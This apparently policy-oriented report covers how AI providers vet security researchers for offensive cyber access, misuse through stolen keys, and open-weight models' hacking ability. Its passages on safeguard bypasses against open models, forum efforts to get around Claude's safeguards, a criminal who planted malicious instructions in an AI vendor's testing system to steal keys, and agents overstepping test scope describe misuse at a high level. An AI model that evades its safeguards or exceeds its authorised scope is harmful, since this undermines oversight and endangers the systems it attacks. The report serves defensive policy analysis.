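Independent bug hunters, who earn rewards for reporting flaws in companies' products, can apply for Anthropic's Defense Access on any paid plan. They need a government photo ID, must describe their work and confirm their account's security controls, and may have to take a live selfie. The access covers bounty research they do independently and within the bounty programme's rules.

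With Defense Access, the hunter can use Mythos 5.2 to check whether a flaw is real, but not to develop exploits or run penetration tests. This is awkward because a working exploit is often the best proof that a flaw matters. The earlier program had only one access level, which allowed basic penetration testing. A hunter who joins now gets stronger models but, under the stated rules, may do less with them.

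The hunter can apply for OpenAI's Blue tier, which requires them to be at least 18 and use a hardware security key. Approval would loosen safeguards on GPT-6 Sol but not on GPT-6.2 Astra. The August announcement described both Blue and Red as available to approved individuals. Individuals can no longer apply for Red, although OpenAI says some may have it as an exception.

The in-house testing team of a supermarket chain can get much more. Anthropic would consider it for Red Team Access if the company met the security requirements and supplied:

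- proof of a security programme, such as a current security certificate, the relevant part of its annual report or a paid bounty programme at least a year old
- the name, leader and approximate size of the testing team
- confirmation that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance
- evidence of skill, such as testers' professional certificates, published research or a redacted test report

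The team could then develop exploits and attack the chain's own systems. It would need another approval to test a supplier's systems as a service, and it could not do the work reserved for Specialized Access. If the company qualified for Defense Access, it would have that access while it waited.

OpenAI's requirements for the same team are less specific. A company administrator submits the application, and OpenAI may ask about the company's security abilities, its intended work and the workspace it will use. Red approval would give the team GPT-5.6-Cyber and looser safeguards on the newest general models. To use GPT-6 Cyber, the team would need separate approval and a verified security setup, and the API accepts requests for that model only from approved IP addresses.

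A small penetration testing firm has a harder time because it works on other people's systems. It can qualify for Anthropic's Red Team Access with one well-known credential in its own name, such as a testing accreditation or recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued flaw. Without one, it must have been registered for at least a year, publish information about its services, employ at least two testers with offensive security certificates and show recent client work. A new firm or a lone consultant could not meet that second set of requirements, however skilled.

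Even after approval, the firm could use Claude only on its own systems. To serve clients, it would have to register a managed service, in which its staff operate the model, review the results and give clients the reports. Anthropic aims to decide these applications in about a week. It does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves.

OpenAI's rules are less clear for this firm. They allow Daybreak on systems a user has explicit permission to test, as in a normal client engagement, but forbid its use in "customer-facing workflows". OpenAI directs companies with outside customers to a partner programme. According to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), partners can use the models in penetration tests for clients but cannot pass on direct access. The named partners are mostly large companies such as Accenture, IBM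 and KPMG, but include security specialists such as SpecterOps. A five-person firm would be wise to get written confirmation before using Daybreak on a client's network.

### Giving defenders a head start

A provider can also withhold a new model from the public and give selected defenders early access, so that they have time to find and fix flaws before attackers get something similar. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. The company also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

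Anthropic justified the delay by citing flaws the model had already found. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. An attacker with the same model could have found these flaws too, and the maintainers would have had no warning.

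In June, Project Glasswing expanded to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency had also received access. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and acknowledged that, to its knowledge, no developer yet had safeguards strong enough for a general release. A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strict safeguards.

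Anthropic reported that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. According to Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026), partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Anthropic believes the true impact was at least five times greater because the figure comes from a survey of a limited number of partners.

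These are mostly counts of flaws found, and a flaw remains dangerous until someone writes a fix and users install it. In October, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. The project gave defenders a head start, but their ability to use it depended on how fast they could patch.

Anthropic has tried to give more defenders access to Mythos 5's capabilities without letting them prompt the model. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a scanner that runs Mythos on a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. The user can't tell the model to write an exploit, which removes much of the danger, though the list would still be useful to someone who scanned code stolen from another company.

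Glasswing began as an emergency measure for one model, but it has become part of a permanent system now that its members are moving into the Specialized tier.

### Who gets left out

Excluding individuals from the offensive tiers is defensible, since a person working alone has no employer to run a background check or control the laptop. But it treats the lack of an employer as a sign of risk, and independent researchers do some of the work that verified access is supposed to protect. Providers respond that most defenders don't need the offensive tiers. That is probably true of people who analyse malware or fix code, but much less so of bug hunters.

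Small firms face proportionally higher costs. A bank already has managed devices, background checks and an annual report, whereas a three-person firm may have to buy or create them. Anthropic helps by accepting alternative evidence from firms without accreditation, and anyone it rejects can apply again after seven days. Small companies that want protection rather than direct access can also hire an approved partner. This is reasonable for a dentist's office, but it doesn't help a small testing firm that competes with those partners for clients.

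Foreign firms may face obstacles that better security can't remove, such as their country's laws. Anthropic considers an organisation's legal environment and the risk that someone could compel it to share access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These concerns are sensible, since a government could order even an honest local firm to hand over its account.

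The US government's role makes access more difficult. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* records that, after the June export controls, the company first restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. A European team that tests power grids must now go through a review that involves a foreign government to get the highest tier. Anthropic says it is working with US officials to make more organisations eligible, in the United States and abroad.

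These arrangements give private companies considerable power to decide who counts as a defender. Helton complained in April that Mythos was available only to those "hand-selected by Anthropic". The October programme is an improvement because it has published criteria and an open application, but Anthropic can still narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. One of OpenAI's criteria is an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security ecosystem, which favours organisations that are already prominent, though OpenAI says buying its products can't guarantee approval.

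Providers also have an incentive to be too cautious with unfamiliar applicants. A provider loses one customer if it rejects an honest small firm, but could face a scandal if it approves a criminal. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body with government and industry members might eventually be the best home for large security projects like Glasswing. Such a body could also set common standards for vetting. For now, an applicant rejected by one company can try the other, which has a different policy. In May, CyberScoop described Daybreak as more open than Anthropic's tightly restricted Mythos, though still carefully gated.

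### When an approved account does harm

An identity check can show who someone is without showing what they will do. One of the undergraduates in GTG-10007, a group that Anthropic said was based in Changsha, was interviewing for a job at a security company, and with that job they might have looked like a suitable user. Honest testers can also go too far, as most participants who used an agent did in the experiment by Yu and colleagues.

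Both providers respond with monitoring, legal commitments and the threat of removal. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes Anthropic's programme as a trade in which specialists accept closer surveillance in return for fewer filters. Anthropic therefore requires data retention, with some exemptions.

The trade is fair, but monitoring is harder than with ordinary users. Verification makes attackers rarer, but those who remain are harder to recognise because an approved tester's routine work resembles an attack. Anthropic asks in-house teams to confirm that someone authorises each test, but a monitor can't tell from a general confirmation whether a particular target is authorised.

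OpenAI acknowledges that looser safeguards bring risks from the model as well as from its users. It urges Daybreak customers to define which systems are in scope, work in isolated environments and have a second agent review risky actions. These precautions mainly guard against mistakes.

Approved accounts are also unusually attractive to thieves. The hacktivist GTG-50029 relied on stolen API keys, and would have faced fewer blocks with keys from an approved tester. Replacing keys every seven days limits the damage, but one of the ShinyHunters mass thefts took less than two days. Anthropic's decision to end the use of API keys in Defense Access therefore makes a practical difference. Hardware keys protect the login, but malware on an approved user's computer might be able to use an open session, which is a good reason to require managed devices in the highest tier.

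Unauthorized users can also get around careful customer vetting. Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) says that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its restricted release. Fortune (2026) adds that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group reportedly used the model regularly but not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through an outside vendor's systems.

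## Which attackers can one provider's limits not reach?

The forum members who reportedly used Mythos Preview from its first day relied on access meant for someone else, and many attackers reach Claude in a similar way. Others don't need Anthropic or OpenAI, because they can download a capable model and run it themselves. Free frameworks supply much of the software that turns a hosted or downloaded model into an attack tool.

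### Stolen and resold access

In September 2026, Anthropic listed what a thief gains from a stolen API key: something to sell, computing power at the victim's expense, and cover, because the provider's records attribute the activity to the key's owner. ShinyHunters affiliates used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain, which they breached. The hacktivist GTG-50029 mixed requests made with stolen keys into the rightful owners' traffic, which makes an account's history much less useful to a provider looking for unusual behaviour.

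Thieves can get some keys without breaking in, because customers leave them in public code, mobile apps and websites. Criminals search these places constantly. One ShinyHunters affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps to look for passwords and keys of all kinds. Brokers then sell stolen AI access to resellers, who offer cheap use of a leading model and switch to another key when one runs out.

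GTG-50021, a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, ran a reseller business that advertised discounted Claude access but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole the customers' Anthropic logins, which the group sold to other resellers.

GTG-50020, the Russian-speaking criminal who tried to reach an unreleased Claude model, had previously attacked hotel booking and financial technology companies and sought $1.5 million to $2.5 million for one victim's data. The actor then planted malicious instructions in an AI vendor's automated testing system, obtained the keys it held for several providers' models, and ran attacks with those keys from then on. The campaign against about thirty AI companies in about four days came from the same infrastructure and repeated one successful approach with small changes for each target.

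Anthropic stresses that the actor never breached Anthropic's systems, but the stolen keys were held by a vendor, where no provider could protect them directly.

Attackers who use stolen access still send their requests to the provider's servers, where the model can refuse them and classifiers can block them. They mainly escape the controls that depend on identity, such as bans and vetting, which is why providers set strict login rules for approved security teams.

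Three countermeasures deal with different parts of this trade:

- Short-lived credentials make a copy left in public code worthless before long. They help less when the thief has malware on the victim's computer. Anthropic describes criminals who distributed fake versions of tools such as Claude Code, and whose malware kept sending them new logins after the victim had reset the old ones.
- Leaked-key detection means searching public code for exposed keys and cancelling them, ideally before a criminal finds them. It can't find a key that someone stole from a private system.
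- Authorised purchase is Anthropic's advice to customers, who should be suspicious of any discount that sends their data through an unknown intermediary. This protects honest bargain hunters but won't discourage a buyer who wants stolen access.

### Self-hosted models in early 2026

A self-hosted model runs on hardware that the user owns or rents. The user needs no account with the model's developer, so the developer has no account to ban and no records to review. In January and February 2026, Check Point Research found criminals of all skill levels looking into self-hosting for these reasons.

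Forum users were mostly disappointed with local models. They estimated that a customised model would cost $5,000 to $50,000 and take 3 to 12 months to train, and warned that it would still hallucinate. A seller of attack tools called local models "more of a burden than something productive" but still found commercial ones useful. In tests by RAPTOR's developers, commercial models consistently produced exploit code that compiled, at about three cents per flaw, while code from local models was often broken.

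Criminals also tried to get around providers' limits by buying "Dark AI" services, which sellers advertise as models with the safeguards removed. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, a March 2026 study of cybercrime forums, reports long, excited discussions of these services, but the conversations that users posted were mostly about illicit topics in very general terms. One widely reported service soon left the market.

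### How far open-weight models have come

Check Point's finding is now badly out of date because the best open-weight models have improved greatly since February. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone can download, run and modify it.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), put the gap between open-weight and closed models at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as the older Opus 4.5. AISI estimated that a full-length attempt at this attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2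 and $85 with either Claude model.

Tests of exploit writing in the same month showed a larger gap. The US standards agency NIST reported that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 32% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets towards a working exploit. It outscored GLM-5.2, but leading US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

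Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, an open model, in August. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, judged that it could build complete exploits by itself, as Claude Mythos Preview had done in April. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests but failed against Claude with its safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor with an interest in making open models look risky, but others also rated GLM-5.3 highly. The security firm Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the firm's best recorded result for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, placed it 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models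 on an index from the research group Epoch AI.

Epoch AI also tried GLM-5.3 on real software. Mozilla publishes the code for Firefox's security fixes before the fixes reach users, and an attacker can study that code to find flaws that users' copies still have. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that the model did this for all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, each time producing a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, although the researchers spent over $100,000 on the Firefox work as a whole, including the test environment. Spending a similar amount on Chrome produced no working attack. Mozilla has since fixed a separate flaw that the attacks on the latest versions needed.

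The newest results are for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in October. The company said it had cut hacking data before publishing the weights, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, but the model is still a strong attacker. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the model with Anthropic's restricted model from June on three new simulated networks. The results below come from Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*.

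| Simulated network | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Small company following basic security guidance, attacker starts inside | 3 of 10 attempts succeeded | 2 of 10 |
| Similar company with further protections, attacker starts outside | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Well-secured network with no known way in | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

With so few attempts, the small differences between the models mean little. Each success on the second network cost Kimi's operator about $42. Nobody was defending the networks, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty, so the same attacks might fail against a company with an alert security team. AISI had switched off Mythos 5's safeguards for the comparison, but Kimi needed no such change because it refused none of the tasks.

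Closed models have improved too. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both beat the third network. So the gap between open and closed models has stayed roughly the same. But Kimi's weights have been public since November, and the model can break into some networks with ordinary protections.

GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, far too many for a normal laptop, so many users will rent it from a hosting company, which could in principle watch for attacks. In Epoch AI's Firefox experiments, no host's safeguards intervened, although the researchers thought their requests looked much like a real attacker's. A group that ran the model on its own servers would avoid even this check.

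### PentAGI and RAPTOR

A model needs a harness to carry out an attack. The espionage group GTG-1002 had to build its own, but attackers can now download tools that do much of the same work. PentAGI is a free framework in which AI agents work through the stages of a penetration test. RAPTOR gives Claude Code some of the same abilities.

Legitimate testers want these tools because a penetration test involves a lot of repetitive checking, and a small team can cover more of a client's network if agents do the routine part. The frameworks save intruders the same labour. Testers also value public frameworks because anyone can inspect them, which matters before running one on a hospital's systems.

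The evidence of misuse is stronger for PentAGI than for RAPTOR. Anthropic names GTG-50020 and GTG-50029 among the groups that used public frameworks like PentAGI, and several operations in its September report ran on such frameworks or on versions derived from them. Check Point saw RAPTOR shared on a forum and thought people were probably testing similar set-ups privately, but it reported no attack that used RAPTOR.

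A provider can't withdraw a framework that someone else published, but it can check the requests that the framework sends to the provider's model. These requests may be easier to recognise because many of the framework's users send similar ones. Once a user connects the framework to an open-weight model instead, the provider can no longer check that user's requests.

### Do limits only move attackers elsewhere?

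Criminologists call it displacement when a crackdown in one place sends offenders to another. Police have seen this with booters, websites that knock other sites offline for a few dollars a month. The FBI seized 15 of them in December 2018. According to *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019), one was back within three days at an address that someone had registered six months earlier and kept in reserve. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) reports that the volume of attacks recovered within weeks.

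Attackers who use AI can also switch providers easily. The intruder in the OALABS logs and the attacker who targeted the Mexican government each used models from two companies. If one company had banned them, they could have carried on with the other's models.

The comparison with booters is imperfect, though, because models vary in quality much more than booters do. An attacker who has to move to a worse model may take longer, pay more or fail. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* concludes from the forums that safeguards create real friction for beginners, and acknowledges that this is a surprising finding for a paper critical of the industry. Check Point saw forum users complain that new ways around Claude's safeguards were costly to develop because the accounts were eventually closed. In the summer of 2026, attackers were also still stealing Claude keys when they could have downloaded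 GLM-5.2. That suggests they thought Claude was better, although stolen keys also provide free computing and a borrowed identity, which are attractive whatever the model.

This evidence mostly predates GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the argument from quality has weakened since. A better model only helps an attacker whose target requires it. If Kimi can get into a small company's network, withholding GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't protect that company, though it may protect a bank with much stronger defences. An attacker without verified access doesn't get the full abilities of the closed models, so they may already do better with an open one.

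The same is true of unvetted defenders. The AI company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach after US models declined to help, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

The more durable benefit of one provider's limits is that they delay attackers. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare, the same kind of head start that Project Glasswing was meant to give.

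In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) doubts that the delay has mattered as much as Anthropic suggested. Earlier in October, Lambert had argued that publishing Mythos's weights in April would have sped up attacks without transforming the danger, and had noted that little visibly changed in the month after GLM-5.3's weights came out. Then a wave of serious software flaws, which some called "Black October", came to light. By the end of the month, Lambert still largely held this view but was "nervous about it".

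Neither the quiet month nor the bad one is strong evidence. Attackers need time to adopt a new model, and victims need time to notice an attack. A rise in disclosed flaws may also come from defenders finding more of them.

### What evidence would decide

The harm a ban prevents depends on how many attackers switch to another model and what they achieve with it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider bans 100 attackers who were each breaching two organisations a month. Seventy switch to an open model and manage one breach each a month, while the other 30 stop. Monthly breaches fall from 200 to 70, even though most of the attackers are still active. If the open model is as good as the one they lost, the 70 attackers cause 140 breaches a month, and the ban prevents only 60.

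Researchers would therefore need to know how many banned attackers resume, how soon, and how many victims they reach. *Assessing the Aftermath* followed users from one booter service to another after a later round of seizures, using attack data and visits to the notices police had put on the seized sites. To estimate how many banned attackers resume, AI providers could similarly check whether a banned group's network addresses and tools turn up on a competitor's service. Nobody has such records for self-hosted models, so investigators would have to rely on captured servers like those OALABS and Cisco Talos studied, which come disproportionately from careless attackers.

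Researchers could measure the loss of quality more directly by repeating the trial by Yu and colleagues, whose agent ran a DeepSeek model. They would add active defenders to the network and an extra group using a leading closed model with its normal safeguards. This would show whether attackers do worse with the safeguarded model than with an open one. If people did equally well with either model, the case for displacement would be much stronger.

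### Sharing information about threats

If attackers move between providers, the providers can warn one another. The main channel is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as its director told Congress in Frontier Model Forum's *the ai security landscape*. The members signed an agreement to share information in March 2025. It covers weaknesses in models, such as ways around their safeguards, as well as worrying capabilities and threats, according to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*.

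Sharing between providers could have helped when GTG-50020 stole one vendor's keys for several providers' models, because the first provider to notice could have warned the others to cancel the stolen keys to their models. Sharing would also make it harder for a banned group to open an account with another provider the next day.

However, the Forum defines threats mainly as attempts to get into or manipulate AI models. GTG-50020 clearly fits that definition. A criminal who pays for an account and uses it to rob a hospital fits less well, although the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* does include advanced cyber threats. Companies also share most readily when they are the victims. In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company announced that they would share information about Chinese-linked distillation (training a weaker model on a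 stronger one's answers). The think tank FDD (2026) called this a strong first step but thought it would need more explicit government oversight.

Shared warnings can also spread mistakes. If one company wrongly bans a penetration tester, that person could lose access to every major model at once, so it would be safer for a warning to prompt a review than an automatic ban.

Governments can pass warnings to potential victims and pursue attackers, neither of which a provider can do well alone. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that useful information has to reach the right people in time.

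None of this reaches someone who runs an open-weight model privately, because no company sees the activity, so there is nothing to share. The developers of the strongest Chinese open models are not members of the Forum. The White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed models did not cover open ones as of August, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

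For open models, the best time to share information is before release, since a developer can't recall the weights afterwards. Z.ai acknowledged this when it announced GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners evaluated the model. This is a useful precedent, but two weeks is very little time to find flaws, fix them and get the fixes to users.
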